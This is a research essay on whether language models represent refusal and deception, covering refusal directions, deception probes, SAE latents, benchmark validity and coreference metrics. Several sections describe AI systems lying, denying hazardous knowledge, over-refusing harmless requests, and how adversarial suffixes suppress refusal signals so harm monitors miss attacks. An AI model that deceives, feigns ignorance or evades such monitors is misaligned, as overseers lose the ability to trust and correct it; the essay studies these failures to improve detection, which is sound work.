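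Harmless requests that a model refuses are the hardest case to explain. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports the single direction for harmful requests. That direction was consistent across tasks, and steering away from it reduced refusals from 68 to 20 percent. But the activations for wrongly refused harmless requests overlapped with those for requests that the model answered. Joad and colleagues similarly found that the direction separating refused from answered harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for refused harmful ones. If the main direction represented refusal itself, it should appear whenever the model refuses a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues' results at the last token suggest that it does. The studies used different models and methods, which may explain the disagreement.

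Whether the direction represents harm or refusal matters for a safety monitor. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix (a string of text that stops a model from refusing) gave harmful requests almost the same values along the refusal direction as harmless ones. A monitor that used this direction to detect harm would therefore miss harmful requests when the suffix stopped the model from refusing them. Zhao and colleagues found that some other attacks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. Their detector, which uses the harm signal, correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion attacks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

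The evidence on refusal therefore supports a claim about use, namely that in a range of open models, one direction is enough to turn most refusals of harmful requests on or off. A direction built from several categories extends that control to other reasons for refusing. The evidence that either direction tracks refusal in general is much weaker, because the wording of refusals, the judgment of harm and refusals of harmless requests can all vary without a matching change in that direction.

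### Lies that probes can detect

The evidence on deception comes mainly from probes, many of which do well in the settings their designers tested. The standard probe that Natarajan and colleagues evaluated was nearly perfect when prompts openly told the model to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes another probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025. They asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No" and read the activations at that point. The probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

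Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge factual statements under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. The deceptive instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97 to 10 percent, so it usually lied when told to. Linear probes could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under all three instructions, and did so best in the middle and later layers. Predicting the answer doesn't amount to detecting deception, because the model answers "False" both when it honestly rejects a false statement and when it lies about a true one.

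Long and colleagues' analysis of SAE latents comes closer. On simple statements about cities, the latents changed sharply between the truthful and deceptive instructions around layers 10 to 15, and much less between the truthful and neutral ones. The truthful and neutral instructions are also worded differently, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the larger change. But the deceptive instruction also requires the model to reverse its answer. A useful control would be a puzzle in which the model must give the opposite answer without intent to mislead.

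### Testing probes on other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its test sets:

- Convincing Game: the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human.
- Gender Secret: developers trained the model to know a user's gender and keep it secret, and the model denies knowing it.
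- Harm-Pressure Choice: in a harmful context, the model picks an answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity that contradicts what it believes.
- Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report: the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, although it does know.

They trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using standard examples of true and false responses and 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They read the activations at two depths, 20 and 66 percent of the way through the model. For comparison, they trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. In the table, the first AUROC in each pair is for the shallower layer.

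| Test set | Logistic probe, other data | Follow-up probe, other data | Probe from the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The last column (0.75 to 1.00) is more fairly compared with the middle column (0.12 to 0.55) than with the first (0.13 to 0.84). The probes in the middle and last columns read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The first column uses different activations, so it differs from the last in two ways. The fairer comparison makes the failure to transfer look worse.

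The high scores in the last column show that something in the activations separates lies from honest answers within each test set, but not that this something is deception. For example, every lie in the Knowledge Report set is a denial of knowledge, so a probe that only recognised denials would do well if most of the honest answers were admissions. The probes for malicious requests that had learned wording instead of intent had the same problem.

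### What an AUROC of 0.13 means

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer only 13 percent of the time. Its scores therefore do vary with lying, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would raise the AUROC to 0.87 on the Knowledge Report set but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on the Convincing Game, so neither sign works for both. At the default threshold, the probe at the deeper layer flagged 99 percent of the lies in the Convincing Game and none in the Knowledge Report set.

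Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is "inverted" compared with its representation of a false denial under safety pressure. A simpler explanation is possible. Suppose a probe's score is

$$\text{score} = d + 2a,$$

where $d$ is 1 for a lie and $a$ is 1 for a response that makes a positive claim. If all the lies in the training data make positive claims, they score 3, and honest answers score at most 2, so the AUROC is 1. In a test where the lies are denials and the honest answers are admissions, the lies score 1 and the honest answers 2, so the AUROC is 0. Nothing in this example is inverted inside the model, and the probe even contains a correct signal for lying. It just gives more weight to something that went along with lying in the training data.

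The scores were low across different probes and models. Four other types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the Knowledge Report set, and Moustafa and colleagues report that the original benchmark found 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B with another simple probe. The effect was weaker on Gemma 2 27B, where the logistic probe scored 0.35. SAE latents from that model gave 0.31, so splitting the activations into latents didn't isolate a more general signal.

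Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and training on all three was not the best choice for any test set. This counts against a common direction that is easy to find, since more varied training data might be expected to help a probe find what different lies have in common. The result is not decisive, because all three kinds of lie came from one dataset that differs from the test sets in many other ways, and the comparison has no significance tests.

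### Latents labelled "deception"

SAE latents offer another way to look for deception, because many already have labels that mention it. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested some of these latents in a game of hidden roles. The model reads a transcript in which it is the secret leader of one side and needs votes from the other players, who demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, although each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10.

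Gemma's latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 latents up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, including some labelled as tactical deception, and the model generally kept lying. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the method worked for at least some topics.

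These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the labels without further checks. A monitor built on the "deception and betrayal" latent would have missed most of these lies. But the results don't show that the models have no representation of deception.

The labels may be wrong. A latent that is active on stories about betrayal could get the label "deception" without responding to the model's own lies. A label can also depend on the examples used to produce it. In Joad and colleagues' study, the same latent was labelled "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on prompts about the model's capabilities. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose latents by searching their labels, so they could have missed one that tracks lying but has a different label. Long and colleagues avoided this by looking for the latents whose activity changed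 most.

DeLeeuw and colleagues may also have steered at the wrong layer. Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50, and a model could represent the decision to lie in an earlier layer. Or the concept may be split over many latents, so that turning down one at a time leaves the rest active. Feature absorption could have the same effect if a more specific latent, say for bluffing in games, replaced the general one. The steering results weren't entirely negative, though. When DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed three latents together, the model did occasionally stop lying, but its answers became much less coherent. Steering with another latent, for people falling for deception, could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

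Finally, the lies may differ in kind from the deception that matters for safety. The person who wrote the prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win" and knows which side it is on, so a latent that tracked attempts to mislead the user might correctly stay inactive. Smith and colleagues raised this problem with role-play for deception datasets in general.

The study also doesn't show whether the secrecy latent tracks lying. It reports no activation rates and doesn't compare the lies with honest answers in the same game. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the latent might be active whether or not the model lies.

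A second experiment in the same paper, on insider trading, found that SAE activations did separate responses in which a model made an illegal trade from those in which it refused. The latents that differed most were for quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code that executes trades. The separation therefore seems to reflect whether the model traded more than whether it was deceptive.

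A probe can often tell lies from honest answers when its training data come from the same setting, but the evidence doesn't show that any of these probes or labelled latents tracks deception in general. Whether a general representation of deception exists is still open. The mixed refusal direction worked across 11 categories, but it was built from those same categories. The mixture of lies didn't help, but those probes were tested on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison would leave one category of refusal out of the mixture and test whether the direction still controls refusal in that category.

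## Does averaging scores or using a standard benchmark solve the problem?

The number of refusal concepts a model seems to have depends on the measure. Coreference researchers faced the same problem when their scores ranked systems differently. They responded by averaging the scores and agreeing on one program to compute them. The closest equivalent in interpretability is SAEBench, a shared set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

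### The CoNLL average

The CoNLL score averages MUC, B-cubed and entity-based CEAF, following a 2009 proposal by Denis and Baldridge. In the 2011 and 2012 competitions, the three scores disagreed enough for averaging to matter. In the corrected results that Pradhan and colleagues later published, a 2011 entry named song ranked first of 18 under MUC, thirteenth under entity-based CEAF and seventh on the average.

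In *Critical Reflections on Evaluation Practices in Coreference Resolution*, Ilić Holen (2013) measured the disagreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between MUC and entity-based CEAF, τ was only 0.22 for the 2011 entries and 0.46 for the 2012 entries. Faulty software probably caused some of the disagreement, because the paper appeared before the corrected scorer. The corrected results for the English entries give 0.52 and 0.75, though Ilić Holen may have compared a slightly different set of entries.

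There is a good case for averaging, because MUC penalizes merging only lightly, B-cubed penalizes leaving mentions alone only lightly, and these weaknesses partly offset each other. Moosavi and Strube scored two worthless responses on the 2012 test set. Putting all the mentions a system had found in one cluster scored 44.28 under MUC but only 4.91 under B-cubed and 2.80 under entity-based CEAF, for an average of 17.33. Leaving every mention on its own scored 0 under MUC, 26.20 under B-cubed and 9.08 under entity-based CEAF, for an average of 11.76. The leading systems of the time averaged about 63, so nobody could have won by exploiting the weakness of a single score.

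### Errors that don't cancel

Moosavi and Strube object that averaging three unreliable scores doesn't produce a reliable one. Averaging does reduce errors that are independent or point in opposite directions, but it preserves an error that the scores share. B-cubed and entity-based CEAF, which make up two thirds of the average, both reward a system for finding a mention even when it then puts that mention in the wrong group.

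The outputs that Moosavi and Strube deliberately improved and damaged show how much of this fault survives. They had also made a second damaged version, with 283 large wrong clusters instead of 1,350 wrong pairs. Averaging their figures for the three scores gives:

| Output | CoNLL average |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.39 |
| 1,075 wrong mentions deleted | 63.06 |
| 1,350 wrong pairs added | 63.31 |
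| 283 large wrong clusters added | 64.34 |

The average falls when the output improves, and it rises by almost a point when someone adds large clusters that contain only errors. That increase is larger than the difference between the three leading systems, which scored between 63.0 and 63.4.

Two of those systems were practically tied on the average, at 63.02 and 63.04, but the first was significantly better under LEA, at 56.10 against 55.21. (Strube co-developed both the first system and LEA.) The first system's advantage under LEA came from precision, which was about four points higher, while its recall was about one point lower. An average of three precisions is hard to interpret because each score counts something different.

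The 2012 entry xu ranked fifth under LEA but ninth on the average. Moosavi and Strube suspect that the reason is credit for misplaced mentions. Two of the entries ranked above xu contained 1,850 and 1,735 mentions with no correct link, while xu contained 757. This disagreement doesn't show which ranking of xu is right. The altered outputs are stronger evidence against the average, because we know which of those outputs is better.

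Averaging also can't help when every score ignores the same thing. In one of Ilić Holen's examples, a text mentions Chang Mei-liang five times, once by name and four times by pronoun. The system found three of the pronouns but missed the name. The mean F1 of five scores for this cluster was 67.6 percent, although a reader would learn from the system's output only that the text mentions some woman. Changing the weights of the five scores wouldn't fix this, because they all give equal credit for "she" and a full name. The example can't show how often this problem occurs, since Ilić Holen relied on personal judgement and on 21 clusters from five short texts.

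### What the reference scorer repaired

The competing variants of B-cubed made published values hard to compare, and some also behaved strangely. In the earlier example, the key cluster is {a,b,c} and the response is {a,b,d}. If the system also returns c in a cluster of its own, which is another mistake, one variant raises the precision from 0.556 to 0.667, while the original formula lowers it from 0.444 to 0.333. Pradhan and colleagues also found that the scorers for the 2010, 2011 and 2012 competitions had computed BLANC on mentions that systems had detected, although its definition at the time covered only the key's mentions.

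According to CoNLL's *Reference Implementation of Coreference Scoring Algorithms*, a committee of experts consulted one of the inventors of B-cubed and agreed on how to compute each score. Their agreement led to a free program with published test cases. Anyone who runs it on the same response and key gets the same numbers.

But a correct program only computes a score as its inventors defined it. Even the corrected scorer gave Moosavi and Strube a MUC F1 of 87.91 for joining all the mentions in each section of the test set.

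A shared scorer doesn't make results from different datasets comparable either. In *Coreference Resolution across Corpora*, Recasens and Hovy (2010) tested one system, in several configurations, on news texts that two projects, OntoNotes and ACE, had annotated under different rules. Singletons made up about 82 percent of the key clusters in the OntoNotes version and 62 percent in the ACE version. The baseline that links nothing therefore had a B-cubed F1 of 84.2 on OntoNotes and 67.5 on ACE. It beat four of the six methods that did link mentions when scored on OntoNotes, but came last on ACE.

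Under each metric, the methods that did link mentions ranked in roughly the same order in both versions. Among these methods, the one that linked most freely scored highest on MUC, and a cautious one that linked only noun phrases with the same main word scored highest on B-cubed. So the annotation rules mainly changed how high the scores were and where the empty baseline ranked, while the choice of metric determined which linking method came first.

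According to Recasens and Hovy, one can draw definite conclusions about systems only if they are tested on exactly the same corpus, with the same preprocessing, and all three scores agree. This rule is stricter than averaging and would leave the two tied systems above unranked, because MUC and entity-based CEAF score the first higher and B-cubed scores the second higher. That seems right if there is no reason to trust one score over another, but competition organizers have to name a winner.

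### What the shared tasks use now

The average is still the official score in the yearly competition on multilingual coreference resolution. The competition grew from 22 datasets in 17 languages in 2025 (*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*) to 27 datasets in 19 languages in 2026. In *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) write that they ranked systems by the CoNLL average without singletons, as in earlier editions. They counted a mention as found if the system identified its main word. They reported LEA and BLANC only as secondary scores.

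The organisers leave out singletons because many of the datasets don't mark them, according to the official task page, ÚFAL's *CRAC 2026 Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026). This also removes the singleton effect, but B-cubed and entity-based CEAF can still reward mentions in the wrong group. Novák and colleagues report separately how well each system finds mentions, so readers can check whether that explains a high average.

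Making LEA the official score in 2026 would have made little difference, because LEA, BLANC and the three parts of the average all ranked the systems in almost the same order. This is the best evidence for the average, though the systems' averages ranged from 35 to 77, and large gaps are easy to detect with any score.

Other choices in the scoring mattered more. LatticeNLP, the best system based on a large language model, scored 74.3 under the official rule but 41.8 when mentions had to match exactly, because it marks only the main word of each mention. PortNLP dropped only from 68.7 to 65.3, so it would have won the large language model track under exact matching. DAggerCoref scored slightly higher than Stanza when singletons were excluded (67.6 to 67.0) but much lower when they were included (58.8 to 68.5), because it doesn't output them.

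The 2026 data also contained an error that no scorer could have detected. When the organisers converted a collection of Latin texts to the common format, their program left out some of the annotators' groupings. The baseline system scored 6.8 on these texts before the organisers fixed the conversion, and about 37 in a preliminary test afterwards. That change alone would raise the baseline's average over the 27 datasets by about 1.1 points.

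### SAEBench and what it measures

SAEBench lets everyone run the same tests on any sparse autoencoder (SAE), as the reference scorer did for coreference systems. Researchers use the results to choose between designs, often based on small differences. In 2026, Chanin audited six of its tests. The first trains a probe on a few latents to detect a concept, and a newer version, sae-probes, does this on 113 datasets instead of 5. The six also include automated interpretability scoring and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others.

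Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of four professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe, then subtracts the average accuracy lost by the other three probes from the accuracy lost by that one. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that learned to recognise a profession from biased data, in which, for example, every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back. The usual number of latents to remove is ten.

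Chanin first checked that the software gives results comparable to those SAEBench's developers had published. For one public SAE, eight of nine scores were within 0.012 of the published ones. The ninth, SCR with 500 latents removed, differed by 0.042, about as much as it varies between runs. So differences in software can't explain the problems Chanin found.

To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, if each SAE is scored once, for a researcher to be 95 percent confident that the SAEs differ.

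| Test | Mean | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

With 50 latents removed, another SAE would need nearly twice this one's TPP score for a researcher to call it better from a single run. The variation was 39 percent with the usual ten latents removed.

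These percentages look worse when the mean is close to zero. A score can also be almost perfectly repeatable and still be poor at telling SAEs apart. In a comparison of four very different SAEs, the spread of their TPP scores with 50 latents removed was at least 3 times as large as the fluctuation within a single training run. For automated interpretability, the spread was only 1.8 times as large.

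### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained those four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Most scores rose, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. With ten removed, TPP rose for all four, while SCR still fell for two.

Chanin takes the decline to mean that these tests measure something other than quality. That is probably right, but training could in principle make an SAE worse at one task while improving it overall. The trends also leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they compare longer with shorter training and don't show that an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one.

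The tests also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin computed the correlation between each pair of rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The average was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four variants of a single design, which is the kind of comparison researchers usually need to make.

Averaging several tests wouldn't help much there. If $k$ tests have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, and their errors are independent, the average of all $k$ should correlate with the average of $k$ other such tests at about

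$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For three tests, this is 0.70 if $r$ is 0.44 and 0.21 if $r$ is 0.08. So averaging works reasonably well when the SAEs are already easy to tell apart, but poorly when they are similar.

Low agreement would be correct if the four variants were equally good, but they differ in some respect, since reconstruction error ranked them in the same order in each of three separate training runs. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests with artificial features, an SAE could reconstruct activations well while recovering almost none of the features. The scores that best tell similar SAEs apart may therefore have little to do with whether their latents match concepts.

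### Checking the scores against known features

To test whether a score measures the right thing, which noise and disagreement can't show, Chanin compared the benchmark scores of the 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with how closely their latents matched the known features.

Probing with 16 latents did fairly well, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.87 depending on how complex the concept was. TPP's correlation was −0.03 when ten latents were removed. It rose to 0.42 when the test used rarer features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, which suggests that TPP responds to something else. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when ten latents were removed and −0.64 when 500 were, so changing only that setting could reverse the ranking.

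At the usual setting, SCR did no worse on this test than some versions of probing. The stronger evidence against SCR is that it ranked a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built directly from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs.

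Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The artificial data couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL, because random directions have no meaning that anyone could describe in words. The audit therefore shows that automated interpretability results are repeatable, but not that they are right.

In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent kept its pattern of activity but received another latent's direction. Steering the model with one of these latents would push it in an unrelated direction. Yet the automated interpretability score was 0.790 before and after, and both probing scores barely changed, because these tests depend only on when a latent is active. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, SCR from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. If researchers drop TPP and SCR, RAVEL will be the only remaining test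 of the six that can detect this kind of damage.

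## How should a claim that a model represents a concept be tested?

A repeatable score can still be wrong. Psychologists and social scientists, who have long dealt with this problem, say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. Porada uses their methods to examine coreference evaluations.

### What construct validity requires

Nobody can observe a theoretical quantity directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe. Porada's example is temperature, measured with two thermometers. If $\tau$ is the true temperature, the readings are

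$$x_1 = w_1\tau + \epsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = w_2\tau + \epsilon_2,$$

where each $w$ is a weight and each $\epsilon$ is an error. If the errors are independent, the readings can rise and fall together only because of the temperature. Agreement of this kind between different measures of one thing is evidence of convergent validity. But if both thermometers hang in the same sunny window, their errors have a common cause, and their agreement means less. Two deception probes trained on the same lopsided data are in a similar position.

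A good measure also shouldn't follow things it isn't supposed to measure, a property called discriminant validity. Klein's restaurant probes show why a test has to check both that a probe follows the intended concept and that it doesn't follow others. When writers reversed a review's opinion of the service, every near-best probe moved about as it should, by 84 to 119 percent of the distance between bad and good service. When they reversed only the opinion of the food, the same probes moved by anything from −10 to 89 percent. A researcher who tested only changes in service couldn't have told the good probes from the bad ones.

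Porada found problems of this sort in coreference, where seven datasets meant to measure the same ability ranked models differently. Porada also re-evaluated five systems while controlling for the underlying neural network, and most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared. The coreference scores had therefore partly measured the quality of the underlying network.

There is also the problem that Porada calls contestedness, meaning that people define the same thing in competing ways. No formula can fix that.

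### Who may write the key for "deception"?

Deception is more contested than coreference. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) write in *ASSERT* that it could mean stating a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or misrepresenting one's capabilities. For an audit of chatbots, they used a narrower definition, in which the chatbot commits to something important that contradicts the agreed source material or goes further than that material allows. They turned this definition into ten scoring criteria and had language models judge 120 conversations with each of three systems. The table gives the percentage of conversations that met the criteria.

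| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first, and Grok 4.3 found almost nothing wrong with any model. On GPT-5.5's conversations, the totals from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only two points, but the two judges agreed on just 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a user who kept pushing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

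Fogliato and colleagues studied behaviour, not activations, but their counts show how much a latent's score could depend on the key. The two judges flagged about 22 and 24 conversations, with about 10 in common. A latent that matched one judge perfectly would have an F1 of only $2 \times 10/(22+24) = 0.43$ against the other. So an F1 of 0.43 might mean that the latent is poor, or that whoever wrote the key had a different idea of deception.

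In Fogliato and colleagues' pipeline, a language model drafts the definition, and researchers edit it before measuring anything, with help from other interested people where the application calls for it. Fogliato and colleagues admit that researchers still have freedom to choose when they edit. Editing does, however, put their choices in a document that others can inspect.

The earlier evidence suggests adding two restrictions when testing concept claims. Whoever writes the key should not have seen which texts activate the unit, because they might shift the definition toward whatever the unit detects. The language model that described a latent also shouldn't be the only one to label the test texts. If it misunderstands deception, for example, the same mistake will appear in both the description and the key, and will be scored as agreement.

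The choice of what to count depends partly on values. A user who relies on a chatbot's advice may want to count misleading omissions, while a developer may not. Labelling omissions as a separate subtype lets both use the results.

### A procedure

Each step below responds to a fault that researchers have documented. The sequence as a whole is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Define the concept and its subtypes before looking at what activates the unit. Otherwise it is easy to fit the definition to the unit. For the same reason, Oikarinen and colleagues want the texts that suggested a description kept out of the test set.
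2. State whether the claim is that the information is present, that the unit tracks the concept or that the model uses the unit. This determines what counts as good evidence. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, grade the evidence for each kind of claim. For a latent's description, a few activating examples are weak evidence, correct predictions on new positive and negative examples are moderate evidence, and tests with look-alikes are stronger.
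3. Score null baselines in the same way, such as a partly random dictionary and a classifier that reads only the words. What matters is the margin over these baselines.
4. Report precision and recall separately, and recalculate precision for how often the concept occurs in real use.
5. Include negatives that share the topic but not the concept. Where possible, also edit texts so that only the topic or the wording changes. Klein compares such edits with placebo edits, which swap neutral words for synonyms and show how much the score moves for no good reason.
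6. Report recall for each subtype, since an average can hide one that the unit misses completely.
7. Check that the chosen score falls when you delete labels at random and when you add false ones. This tests the score, not the unit, and requires no new labels.
8. Repeat the work with other random seeds and, for a probe, other training samples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds, along with how many latents are dead or duplicates. It also recommends presenting a dictionary as one valid way to divide up the activations, because several others may be equally good.
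9. If the claim is that the model uses the unit, change the unit's activity and measure what happens.

Steps one and two have to come first because nobody can do them honestly after seeing the results. Most of the other steps can go in any order.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, researchers find a latent whose 50 strongest activations are all on lies, and a language model labels it "deception". Before testing that label, the researchers divide lies into four types and collect 250 of each. They also collect 9,000 honest outputs, including 1,000 about lying, such as summaries of fraud trials and advice on spotting scams.

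| Outputs | Number | Latent active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies: invented facts | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Lies: exaggerations | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Lies: false denials of knowledge | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Lies: false denials of its own actions | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Honest, about lying | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Honest, about other things | 8,000 | 30 | 0.4% |

The latent is active on 470 of the 1,000 lies, so its recall is 47 percent, which isn't close to its recall on any of the four types. Its precision is 470/800, or 59 percent. The researchers would have reported 470/500, or 94 percent, if they had left out the honest texts about lying, and 100 percent if they had looked only at the 50 strongest activations.

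Even a precision of 59 percent is too optimistic for a monitor, because a tenth of the test outputs are lies. If 1 output in 1,000 were a lie in real use, and 1 honest output in 100 were about lying, the latent would be active on 0.67 percent of honest outputs. Its precision would then be about 6.5 percent, or 14 false alarms for every correct one. This assumes that the four types of lie are equally common. If all the lies were false denials, recall would be 6 percent and precision less than 1 percent.

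F1 is 0.52 on the test set. It falls to 0.36 both when half the lies lose their label and when another 1,000 outputs gain the label at random, so it passes the label tests. Accuracy fails them because it rises from 91.4 to 91.7 percent when half the lies lose their label.

The claim that the latent represents deception fails this test. The results support a narrower claim, roughly that on outputs like these, the latent is active on 88 percent of invented or exaggerated claims, 6 percent of false denials and 30 percent of honest texts about lying. If the researchers renamed the latent "fabrication" and reported a recall of 88 percent, they would be choosing the concept after seeing the results, so they would need new outputs to test it.

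They would also need to rule out the possibility that the latent responds to bold claims, whether true or false, because both types of lie that activate it assert something and both types that don't activate it deny something. The latent is rarely active on ordinary honest outputs, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a better test would use true statements that sound too good to be true.

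The latent could still help monitor for fabrication if each alarm triggered only a quick second check. But a developer couldn't treat its inactivity as a sign that a denial is honest. The counts also don't show whether another training run would produce the same latent, or whether the model uses it.

### What an intervention adds, and how it can mislead

To find out whether the model uses the latent, the researchers have to change the latent's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists three criteria. Necessity means that switching off the unit removes the concept from the model's responses. Sufficiency means that activating the unit alone produces the behaviour. Specificity means that the effect matches the concept and doesn't extend to others. In the hypothetical case, switching off the latent should make the chatbot invent fewer facts, and turning it up should make the chatbot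 invent more. Neither should affect its summaries of fraud trials. If turning up the latent makes the chatbot talk about lying rather than lie, the latent probably has more to do with the topic than with the behaviour.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a working standard that requires an interpretable feature both to respond reliably to a concept in the input and to change that concept in the output. This standard makes sense for testing whether a model uses a concept, but it is too strict for testing whether a model tracks one, because a model could detect that a user is lying without becoming more likely to lie itself.

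The edit itself needs care because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. If $h$ is the original activation, $D$ is the decoder, and $z$ and $z'$ are the activities of the latents before and after the edit, Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edited activation as

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

This adds only the difference that the edit makes. If researchers instead replace $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction, they also discard everything the SAE failed to capture, and the damage can look like an effect of the latent. They should also try changes of the same size in other directions, since a large enough push in almost any direction may disrupt a model. A good editing score also needs a null baseline, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with their partly random dictionaries.

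A clean effect can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) on patching, in which researchers copy part of the activations from one input into another. The patch changed the model's answer through a route that the model didn't normally use. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose its activations include three numbers:

- $c$ is 1 on lies and 0 on honest outputs, but no later layer reads it.
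- $q$ is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.
- $r$ is 1 on lies and 0 on honest outputs, and later layers do read it.

The model's output is $q + r$, but $q$ normally never varies, so the real mechanism is $r$. Suppose a researcher takes the direction that mixes $c$ and $q$ equally, and copies the activation along it from a lie into an honest output. Both $c$ and $q$ become 0.5, and the model's output rises from 0 to 0.5. The direction predicts lying, and patching it changes the output, even though the model never used it. The output changes because the patch turns a difference in $c$, which has no effect, into a change in $q$.

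An intervention can also fail when the model does use the unit, either because another unit can produce the same behaviour on its own or because the unit has the kind of connections that Anthropic linked to poor steering. A failed intervention is still evidence against the claim that the model uses the unit, but it doesn't affect the claim that the unit tracks the concept.

In practice, one of the two claims can be true without the other. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the SAE latents most closely aligned with a probe for separating true from false statements were not the ones that mattered most to the model's output. Switching off latents that were important to both the probe and the output changed the model's behaviour, while switching off those important only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading. The mismatch was partly due to how the researchers had chosen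 the latents. When they considered how active each latent was, as well as its direction, they found many more that affected behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from this one task.

### What if there is no ground truth?

The procedure needs labels, and Smith and colleagues were largely right that nobody has them for strategic deception. But a researcher can label narrower things. For example, they can check a log to see whether a chatbot deleted a file, and therefore whether its denial is false. The researcher can then make a claim about false denials and leave open whether the denials were strategic. If nobody can label any part of a concept, it is hard to see what would justify naming a latent after it.

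In some fields, experts can supply the key. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a paper on predicting clinical trial results, compares latents with expert clinical annotations. SAE latents matched the annotations far more often than single neurons or the units of a random dictionary did. A second language model was also given only a unit's name and asked to find the passages where that unit was active, and it succeeded far more often for SAE latents.

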